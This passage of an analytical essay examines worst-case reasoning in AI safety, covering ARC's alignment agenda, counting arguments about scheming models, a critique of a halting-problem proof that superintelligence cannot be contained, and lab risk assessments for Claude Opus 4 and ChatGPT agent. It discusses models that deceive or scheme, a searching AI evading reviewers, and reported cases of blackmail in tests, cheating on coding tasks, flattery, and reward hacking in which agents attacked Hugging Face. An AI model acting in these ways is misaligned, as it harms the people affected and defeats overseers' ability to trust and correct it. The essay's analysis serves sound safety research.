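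This is a good reason to want a technique that passes the simple tests, but a technique could fail them and still work in practice. If real networks happen to represent diamonds much as people do, training on easy questions might be enough. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. It accepts this limitation because the method lets it consider many ideas quickly.

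Another problem is that Christiano doesn't define "plausible". One reader of his essay pointed out that with a loose enough standard, the method rules out anything that could fail in some physically possible world, while a strict enough standard limits it to typical cases. Christiano answered that plausibility is a spectrum and he sees no need to draw a firm line. He said it is fine if the most plausible remaining story becomes less plausible over time, until it is obviously implausible. When another reader asked how he decides that a story is good enough to make him return to working on the algorithm, he said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

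Christiano also draws an analogy with cryptography. Early in modern cryptography, researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They gradually arrived at exact definitions such as semantic security, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents except perhaps their length. He hopes that alignment research is moving towards a precise problem in the same way.

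The comparison is encouraging, but exact definitions are a large part of what makes cryptographic results trustworthy. Christiano also concedes that a theorist in ordinary computer science can specify every point and line of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, whereas nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano and colleagues reduce the problem by accepting only clear failures, where the model gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a simple question despite knowing the right one. Researchers can agree about many such cases without a definition of knowledge, though they might not agree about harder ones.

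The standard might also be impossible to meet, since almost any algorithm might fail under some conditions. Christiano calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns. He admits that his 50% estimate rests largely on intuition, but says that researchers can surprisingly often solve theoretical problems, or at least find out why they can't. He also has a strong sense that egregious misalignment should be preventable. If opening a compressed file made a computer send all its owner's keystrokes to a stranger, he would say that better code could have prevented it, whatever the mathematics of compression.

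One commenter found it bizarre to call egregious misalignment a strange failure, arguing that it is the default result of optimising almost anything and that nobody can write code that reliably avoids it. Christiano agreed that insecure software and misaligned AI are both defaults in some sense if nobody takes extensive precautions. But he argued that these failures are so clearly different from what anyone wants that one can hope to rule them out in all cases, though he did not claim this would be easy.

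### What ARC has concluded since

By late 2024, ARC had given up most of the approaches in its 2021 report. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes a shift to heuristic explanations, which explain how a network produces its behaviour but fall short of formal proof. Such an explanation might reveal that the camera usually shows a diamond because there is one in the room, but that after a certain plan it shows one for a different reason. The developers could then reject the plan without translating all the network's concepts into their own.

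ARC again wanted its approach to work in the worst case, which requires every possible behaviour of a network to have an explanation. ARC calls this requirement the no-coincidence principle and says that counterexamples to it could be obstacles. It had also tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce rare outputs. A method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than sampling outputs at random, but no better than methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the rare output.

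In 2025 ARC focused on estimating a network's average behaviour better than random sampling can. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation behind such an estimate might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because its purpose is to serve as input to an algorithm. Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* why sampling isn't enough. A deceptive model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests before then would be unlikely to reveal the problem, but the failure would be common afterwards.

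David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical that the plan could work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that some facts about a network have no deeper explanation. For example, the network predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training data. ARC has to accept facts like this as given, but if it also accepts "the model always behaves nicely when asked", it could miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could distinguish the two kinds of fact.

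Christiano answered him in 2026, after returning to ARC as executive director. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts about outside data can be taken as given. It would also favour simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", over complicated ones, such as "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano thinks these answers are bolder and easier to prove wrong than those ARC had in 2025. He also says the agenda is meant to show developers how to align systems of the current type, and does not promise that all future AI systems will be aligned.

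Christiano's statement *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes two bets. The first is that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can calculate the rate by analysing the network. Training found the network, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanation. Christiano puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

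He gives ARC a roughly 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks there is a significant chance that a failure would become apparent within 6 to 12 months. The 25–50% estimate from 2021 was for an algorithm that looks good on paper, with no deadline, whereas the new one is for working explanations of trained models within a limited time, so the lower number should not be read as a fall. Still, none of the strategies in the 2021 report has become the solution that ARC hoped for, which strengthens the objection that the standard is unattainable.

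Even so, ARC has kept the method. Its home page, as saved by Longterm Wiki in February 2026, still refers readers to the 2021 report for its research agenda and methodology.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris wrote his essay because he thought people in AI safety often assumed the worst without being clear why. He lists six possible reasons, and they justify different conclusions:

| Reason | What it justifies |
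|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | Expecting a rare flaw to cause harm, unless an adversary could not find it |
| Most of the available options are bad | Expecting harm about as often as the selection process picks a bad option |
| You want a general solution | Solving the pessimistic case first, however unlikely it is |
| Your work matters most in bad scenarios | Working on scenarios that are worse than you expect |
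| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | Spending some effort on preventing each of them |
| People tend to plan too optimistically | Making your estimates somewhat more pessimistic |

The eavesdropper belongs in the third row. If somebody says the assumption is far-fetched, the cryptographer can agree and carry on, but someone relying on either of the first two reasons has to defend a claim about what will happen.

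The fourth reason depends on how likely one thinks disaster is. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the amount of progress on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem. P then rises with d at a rate of P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when success and disaster are equally likely and about 0.01 when either is 99% likely. The same small amount of progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in the first case. This implies that people who think disaster is less likely than not should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, while people who think it more likely than not should work on scenarios that are better than they expect.

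To illustrate the fifth reason, Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins a data-labelling team and poisons the training data. He doesn't consider this very likely, but thinks there are probably 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%.

He credits the sixth reason, the planning fallacy, to Ryan Greenblatt, and doesn't say how much pessimism it supports. It can't justify assuming the worst case on its own, because outcomes that are worse on average than people expect may still be far from the worst possible.

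### Adversaries and training processes

Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse the first two reasons in the table, and says he did so himself until just before he wrote the essay. A misaligned AI searches for a way to cause harm, whereas gradient descent may produce a misaligned AI without optimizing for that result.

Suppose people review an AI's proposed actions, and one in every million possible actions would be disastrous and get past them. If the AI picked 1,000 actions at random, the chance of disaster would be about 0.1%. But a misaligned AI that is good at searching will find such an action and propose it. If it has ten ways to get past the reviewers, blocking nine achieves little, because it can use the tenth.

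Now suppose that training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 models, of which 500 are misaligned. The developers improve the training process so that it can no longer produce 450 of the misaligned ones. That leaves 50 misaligned models out of 550, so the chance of getting one falls from 50% to about 9%. Removing nine-tenths of the misaligned models helps a great deal here because nothing is searching for the ones that remain. The calculation assumes that all the models are equally likely, and the inductive bias of real training could make the result much better or worse.

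Both kinds of reasoning can apply to the same system. If a misaligned AI would almost certainly find any remaining hole in the safeguards, halving the chance that training produces such an AI nearly halves the risk, but closing half the holes barely changes it. Closing some of the holes is more useful against a weaker AI that might miss the rest.

The diamond example also involves both. The search over plans acts like an adversary even if nothing in the system wants to deceive anyone. It selects the plan with the best-looking video, so a single plan that fakes the video convincingly may be enough to cause a failure. The reporter, however, comes from training, and the breaker shows that training could produce the human simulator without estimating how often it would. Christiano and colleagues say they do not need an estimate, since the training strategy has to work "regardless of how likely"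 their test case is. They are relying on the cryptographer's reason, and their result would be misleading as a forecast.

ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, addresses the missing question of frequency by treating "how often will the model cause catastrophe" as a quantity to estimate. It also lists an optional tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons. If these tools worked, developers could use them to detect deception during training and train against it.

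### What to expect and what to work on

Mary Phuong proposes dividing Shlegeris's list into two questions. The first is when to believe that things will go badly, which depends partly on whether there is an adversary or a selection process that mostly picks bad options. The second is when to concentrate on the cases where things go badly, which can make sense even if those cases are unlikely. Wanting a general solution and looking for the most useful work are both relevant to the second question.

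People can therefore agree about how likely a scenario is and disagree about whether to work on it. A researcher might think that existing methods will probably be enough and still spend years on the possibility that they won't. Christiano's position in 2026 is close to this. He guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's work as a backup plan for that case. He bases his estimate on a judgement about whether training could push capable models towards seeking reward or gaining influence however developers set it up, and whether people would still recognise malicious behaviour when an AI assistant pointed it out to them. He does not derive it from the number of failure stories.

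## From "not ruled out" to "likely"

Christiano can reject an algorithm because of a failure story without knowing how likely the story is. People forecasting what advanced AI will do need probabilities, and they sometimes move from "nobody can rule this out" to "this will probably happen" without stating the connecting premises.

### Four claims about a bad outcome

The office robot from the first section shows how far apart the two ends are. There are at least four different things one might claim about the chance that it covers the camera:

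| Claim | For the robot | Premise needed to get here from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No proof excludes it | Nobody has proved that the robot won't cover the camera | |
| It is consistent with what we know | The known facts, taken together, don't imply that it won't | If the known facts excluded it, somebody would have noticed |
| It could happen | The robot can reach the camera, and its network would cover it in some situation it might meet | No unknown fact prevents it |
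| It is probable | The robot will more likely than not cover the camera this year | A probability for each relevant possibility |

The inferences from the bottom of the table to the top mostly hold. If the robot could cover the camera, no fact the developers know rules that out, so no correct proof from those facts does either. Anyone who thinks the robot will probably cover the camera must also think it at least as probable that the robot could.

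Each inference in the other direction needs its extra premise. Suppose the robot's arm reaches two metres, the camera hangs at three, and the robot can't climb or throw. If nobody has compared these figures, nobody has proved that the robot can't cover the camera, even though the known facts rule it out. If nobody has measured the arm, covering the camera is consistent with what the developers know but still impossible. With a longer arm, the robot could cover the camera, but it may have learned habits that make this very unlikely. The middle step is easy to miss in everyday English, because "it's possible that the robot will cover the camera" can mean either that the speaker doesn't know otherwise or that the robot is able to.

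### What a false alarm is worth

In some software engineering tools, "not cleared" is a reason to act. A program checker is sound if it never clears a program that can fail in the way it checks for. A sound checker can't always determine what a program will do, so it flags every program it can't clear.

Suppose a program takes a number x between −10 and 10 and calculates 1/(x·x + 1). A simple checker that tracks only the range of each quantity treats x·x as the product of any two numbers between −10 and 10, so it puts the result between −100 and 100. That range would allow x·x + 1 to be 0, so the checker warns of a division by zero. The warning is false because a square is never negative.

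The more false alarms a checker raises, the less each warning should worry anyone. Suppose a program contains 10,000 divisions, of which 10 can fail, and the checker flags those 10 along with 490 harmless ones. A flagged division has a 2% chance of being faulty, compared with 0.1% for a division picked at random. A checker that flagged all 10,000 would also be sound, but its warnings would not help identify the faulty ones.

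Engineers tolerate the false alarms because they can usually inspect or rewrite the flagged line. Christiano's search for failure stories is similarly cautious, since he rejects any algorithm he can't rule out failure for. To forecast failures from his rejections, someone would have to find out how often the algorithms he rejects actually fail.

### The halting problem and containment

The most literal attempt to infer "no safety" from "no proof" uses a theorem about computers. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total containment of an AI far more intelligent than any human is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes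 and correctly reports whether program R will harm people given input D.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues show that Harm would do exactly this. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm people.

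The first step hurts nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops. Anyone with a working version of Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but its definition of containment is very demanding because the strategy must let every harmless program run. A sound checker that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless would stop every harmful program and fail only this requirement. The theorem shows that such a checker must raise some false alarms. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods exist, with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero. They don't consider that all the errors could be false alarms.

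In the Max Planck Society's press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that a containment algorithm would be unusable because nobody could tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the AI. Operators could solve this problem by keeping the AI switched off until the algorithm clears it, and rejecting it if no answer comes within a month. They would lose some harmless systems, perhaps including very useful ones.

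### All programs and one program

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. For one program with one input, the answer is either yes or no, so either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. The difficulty is finding out which, and people often can. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, whose behaviour is easy to predict. Engineers have also proved much more complicated programs correct, including an operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

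Alfonseca and colleagues try to counter this reply by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that its input is the state of the world, which could contain any program. The problem then arises even for one fixed AI, because giving it different inputs amounts to running different programs. They dismiss formal verification, which means proving programs correct, because it works only for restricted programs and inputs.

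This argument would work for a machine that runs whatever it finds and acts on the results. But CSER points out that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't seem to require running them. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable limits. A web browser, for example, runs code written by strangers. Its makers restrict what any script can do to the computer, and they can check the restriction without knowing the script or whether it will ever stop. The same approach is harder with a superintelligence, because it might do harm through outputs that the restrictions allow, such as a persuasive email. That is a serious problem, but it would remain even if somebody could solve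 the halting problem.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory and no new input must stop or repeat an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, so in principle one can always find out whether it stops. For 1,000 bits this could take about 10³⁰¹ steps, which is too many to run in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers as an example. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes more symbols before it stops than any other machine with the same number of internal states, or at least as many. No procedure can identify every busy beaver. The earlier version of the paper, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), mentions about 40 five-state machines that experts believed, but couldn't prove, would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. The general theorem hadn't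 prevented this, but it took decades, even though these machines are vastly simpler than any AI system.

In the 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss "practical safety", their term for the way people use phones confidently without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They say it isn't obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they concede that computability theory cannot answer the question. This seems right, because their theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs but gives no reason to think that a given AI is more likely to do harm.

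### Counting the ways to be a schemer

People usually use counting arguments to try to show that a threat is likely, not just possible. The best-known concerns schemers, models that behave well in training to get power later. As Joe Carlsmith sets it out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help with nearly all of them. So there are "more" schemers among the models that get a high reward and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

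Carlsmith calls this the strict version and prefers a hazier one. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid producing one. He admits that the argument is "not especially principled".

Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if ordinary training methods have produced goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. People who quote the figure without the condition overstate what he claims. If the condition had a 50% chance of being met, this scenario would add only 12.5 percentage points to the overall risk of scheming. He also says that confusion about goal-directedness is one of his top candidates for how the whole discussion of alignment might be misguided. A model that looks goal-directed in training might not behave coherently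 elsewhere, in which case none of his categories would fit it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new problems, while one that has merely memorised its training data can do almost anything on them. There are therefore "more" memorising networks, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

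They apply the parody to an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 of the pairs. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that get even half of the remaining sums right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate, yet trained networks do learn to add.

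Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data, and found networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but had a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. These networks were often close to the one that ordinary training found, which had a test accuracy of 98.5%. Ordinary training avoided the bad networks even though they were easy to reach.

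### What to count

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line crosses the circle. How likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle?

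| What one picks at random | Chance that the line is longer |
|---|---|
| Its two endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
| A point along a radius, with the line at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| The line's midpoint, anywhere in the circle | 1/4 |

Each method treats all its possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until somebody specifies which method was used to draw the line. The essay argues that "a random AI goal" is no better defined.

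Defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger objects that one should count the settings of a network's parameters rather than the functions they produce, because many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of adjustable memory. A rule for addition takes up 100 bits and the other 900 make no difference, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement the rule. Memorising the training data takes 600 bits and the other 400 determine the answers to new problems, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings memorise, each producing a different function. Functions that memorise therefore outnumber the one that adds by 2⁴⁰⁰ to one, but settings that add outnumber settings that memorise by 2⁵⁰⁰ to one. Counting settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

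In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, since a simpler specification leaves more bits free. This defends the counting method against the parody, but it also changes what someone arguing for scheming has to show.

Suppose that a network has N bits and that every capable model uses b of them for its general abilities. A model with the intended aim needs h more bits to specify it. A schemer needs m bits for the machinery of scheming and g bits for its goal, and any setting of those g bits gives a goal that motivates scheming. The counts are then

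settings with the intended aim = 2^(N − b − h)

settings that scheme = 2^g × 2^(N − b − m − g) = 2^(N − b − m)

The number of possible goals, 2^g, cancels out, so the ratio of schemers to models with the intended aim is 2^(h − m). This ratio depends only on the difference between the number of bits needed to specify the intended aim (h) and the number needed to specify the scheming machinery (m). If h is 20 bits larger than m, there are about a million schemers for every model with the intended aim, and if m is 20 bits larger, the ratio is reversed.

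People disagree about both quantities. Byrnes argues that a powerful AI can already plan and deceive, so scheming needs little extra machinery. Belrose and Pope think it needs a lot, because scheming seems to take long chains of if-then reasoning, while deep networks behave much like collections of shallow ones. Training also favours functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Belrose asks elsewhere whether concepts and values might converge in systems that learn from similar data, which would make the intended aim easy to specify. Nobody has measured h or m. The calculation also assumes that a model stores its goal separately from its other abilities, which may not be true.

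### The measure each side needs

Training doesn't pick settings at random, so even an accurate count of them wouldn't be enough to predict which ones it will pick. A reply in the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares this with evolution. Many intelligent animals have legs because evolution selects for them, even though perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs.

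To show that scheming is likely and not just possible, one has to show that a particular training procedure, with its data and random starting point, has a large chance of producing a schemer. One commenter argues that almost any reasonable way of weighting possible minds gives friendly ones a tiny share of the probability. The essay's reply is that this is another counting argument, applied to ways of weighting minds instead of to minds themselves, and that it has the same weakness.

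Belrose and Pope also need a measure, because they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument doesn't justify this number, since a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it. They have to show that training disfavours schemers, and their reasons for thinking so are brief and mostly theoretical.

Their strongest evidence, that networks do well on new data, also supports their case less than it seems to. A network that has memorised its training data fails ordinary tests on new data, but a schemer would pass them, because it behaves well whenever it expects bad behaviour to get it retrained. Passing these tests therefore doesn't distinguish schemers from models with the intended aim.

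Carlsmith defends his hazy version with an example in which Bob goes to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Carlsmith doubts that we should change our minds much if we then learn that Bob played golf on another day, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Seeing Bob seek out Mexican food in another city should change our minds more, and Carlsmith says that this kind of evidence about training could quickly outweigh any count.

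This is a fair defence of starting with some uncertainty. It doesn't support a particular number such as 25%, because nobody can list the ways to become a schemer as Carlsmith can list the restaurants in Bob's city. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a sensible middle position, that counting arguments provide some evidence but should move us less the less they reflect how developers actually train systems.

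### Who has to prove what

In a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, worried that lobbyists, activists and researchers in Washington were asking for policies that rested partly on unsound arguments about AI danger. One response is that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as aircraft makers do, so it matters less than it seems whether the arguments for danger are sound.

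Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a system would do good if all went well. Building the system is then worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.1%. A regulator could therefore demand strong evidence of safety while thinking that a catastrophe is very unlikely. The regulator is making a claim about what to do, which needs less evidence than the claim that a catastrophe will probably happen.

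But the regulator still needs some evidence that the probability of a catastrophe is above 0.1%, even if it has none that the probability is above 50%. If being unable to rule out a catastrophe were enough, the regulator would have to forbid any technology about which someone could tell a frightening story.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a far stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that systems trained with anything like present methods will develop alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligent systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, and say at the start that their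 critics think their work will destroy the world.

They compare the worry that today's friendly models are secretly hostile to the worry that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. One could even argue that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, but they say a plot is implausible without specific evidence of one.

The example works because we know that many thousands of people have brought food to work and almost none of them poisoned their colleagues. We have no comparable record of AI systems that could have seized power and chose not to. Still, the example shows that a long list of possible bad motives is not evidence that anyone has one.

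### Predictions that today's systems can test

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say their theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human, so a theory of human drives fits them better. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares have reinterpreted every development as compatible with their views, including the unexpected ease of making language models friendly.

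Probability theory limits such reinterpretation. Suppose the theory of alien drives gives an 80% chance of seeing behaviour like this, and a rival theory gives 40%. Someone who initially considers the two theories equally likely should move to 67% in favour of alien drives after seeing the behaviour, but would have had to drop to 25% if it had not appeared. Bad behaviour can therefore support the theory only if good behaviour would have counted against it.

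A forum commenter, S.K., has answered Barnett and colleagues point by point. S.K. argues that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. The absence of attempts is therefore weak evidence that no model wants to. S.K. also thinks that some AI behaviour is alien, such as the fascination with spirals that appeared in both GPT-4o and some Claude models. And even if AI systems did have human drives, S.K. thinks aligning them could be as hard as keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism.

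The first of these replies could be used to explain away any observation, but it can also be tested. If models hold back only because they would fail, they should misbehave more as their real or apparent chances of success improve. Researchers can give a model what looks like an opportunity to misbehave successfully and see what it does, as in the honest tests that Mallen proposes. Misbehavior would be strong evidence of a problem, but good behavior would be only moderate evidence of safety, because the model may behave well when it suspects a test.

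Barnett and colleagues said that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a case of reward hacking on a scale that most people would consider serious. The attack supports the view that precedents are informative, but it also shows that a familiar kind of failure can become much more serious within months, though it isn't evidence that the agents wanted to kill anyone.

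Each side accuses the other of isolated demands for rigour, meaning that it holds opposing arguments to a standard its own would fail. A commenter criticised the phrase "no evidence" in Belrose and Pope's title because even a weak argument provides some evidence. One of the two replied that people normally use the phrase to mean negligible evidence, and that objecting to it here was an isolated demand for rigour.

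Barnett and colleagues are open to a similar charge. They expect developers to make superintelligent AI safe by building successive versions and correcting problems, since there will be many systems between a powerless one and one that can take over the world. They point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That is evidence about those models, but applying it to systems that could resist correction is also an extrapolation. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers will get only one try, and nobody can test this in advance either. Each extrapolation needs its own support, even if the other lacks it.

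### Inferring safety from uncertainty

The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as reassuring. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes this fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He finds it in a post by the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is only one distant possibility among many, and that "we should take the plunge".

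Alexander imagines that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The situation would be about as uncertain as possible, yet nobody would conclude there was nothing to worry about. He then considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work.

It is unclear which past events to compare AI with when estimating the risk that it kills everyone. One argument is that things very rarely kill humanity, so the probability should stay low without strong evidence. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human ancestor and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. He endorses neither figure, and says that choosing between such comparisons takes as much argument as the original question.

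One could also list a hundred things that might happen and give extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of them. Alexander objects that anyone could lower the risk further by inventing more scenarios, such as that the aliens might be missionaries, or that their religion might require them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. This argument for safety has the same flaw that Belrose and Pope find in the argument for scheming.

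Alexander compares giving an unproved claim a probability of zero with early statements that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence was little reason to think the virus wasn't spreading that way.

Alexander's rule for total uncertainty has a problem too. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is "are bloxors greeblic?" But suppose we also know that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plaxic or mibbic. The three statements can't all have a probability of 50%, and "greeblic" got that number only because the question happened to mention it. Alexander reaches his 33% estimate for human extinction from AI by thinking about the question at length, not by applying the rule, so this doesn't count against the estimate. But somebody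 who knows nothing about AI can't derive a 50% risk from that ignorance, any more than Cowen can derive a small one.

Cowen also makes a better point, which Alexander quotes but does not answer. Cowen argues that it is easier to describe how things might be destroyed than how a complicated society would adapt and hold together, so people who reason about the future for long enough tend to become pessimistic. If he is right, the number of failure stories researchers can think of partly reflects how easy such stories are to tell.

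## Worst-case assumptions in published risk assessments

AI companies have to choose safeguards for a new model before they know how dangerous it is. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. But tests often show that a model is near a threshold but not whether it has reached it, so the companies also need a rule for unclear cases.

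Anthropic explained that the policy it followed in 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Like a regulator's demand for proof of safety, this rule requires precautions without implying that the danger is likely.

Both companies have acted on this reasoning:

| Model and date | What testers measured | What the company assumed | What followed |
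|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Novices wrote much better weapons plans with it; other results were mixed | It can significantly help people with basic training to make such weapons | Filters on conversations; tighter security against theft |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over models already near the threshold | It can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | Monitoring of all traffic; account bans |
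| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Strong results in preliminary hacking tests | It may be able to attack well-protected systems without human help | Isolation and monitoring during development; a partial pause |

### Claude Opus 4 and a plan on paper

The most direct test of Opus 4 was a planning exercise, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only group's score.

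Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. This was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet group's true average were 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would be 2.86, which is above the 2.8 limit.

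The internet group scored too high for the Opus 4 group to reach the upper threshold. Even if everyone using Opus 4 had produced a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unattainable if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, which could be at most 0.75. The exercise could therefore help to show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but not that it was above it.

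Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, which was below that test's threshold of 27 and one fewer than the previous model.

Anthropic then released Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes separate language models that check conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company also limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal the large files that contain a model. It called the decision to use these protections precautionary, continued to evaluate Opus 4, and said it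 might remove them if it found that the model did not need them.

Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70, under the same rule and released it with the existing protections. It also ruled out ASL-4, the next level up, for both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Because the rule did not flag every model, the "cannot rule out" finding gave some information about Opus 4.

### ChatGPT agent and small steps

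In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI rated the model "High" capability in biology even though it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold for that rating, which is being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The biosecurity group SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts rated the agent's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. But the agent did worse than the median PhD scientist at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and the experts thought its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

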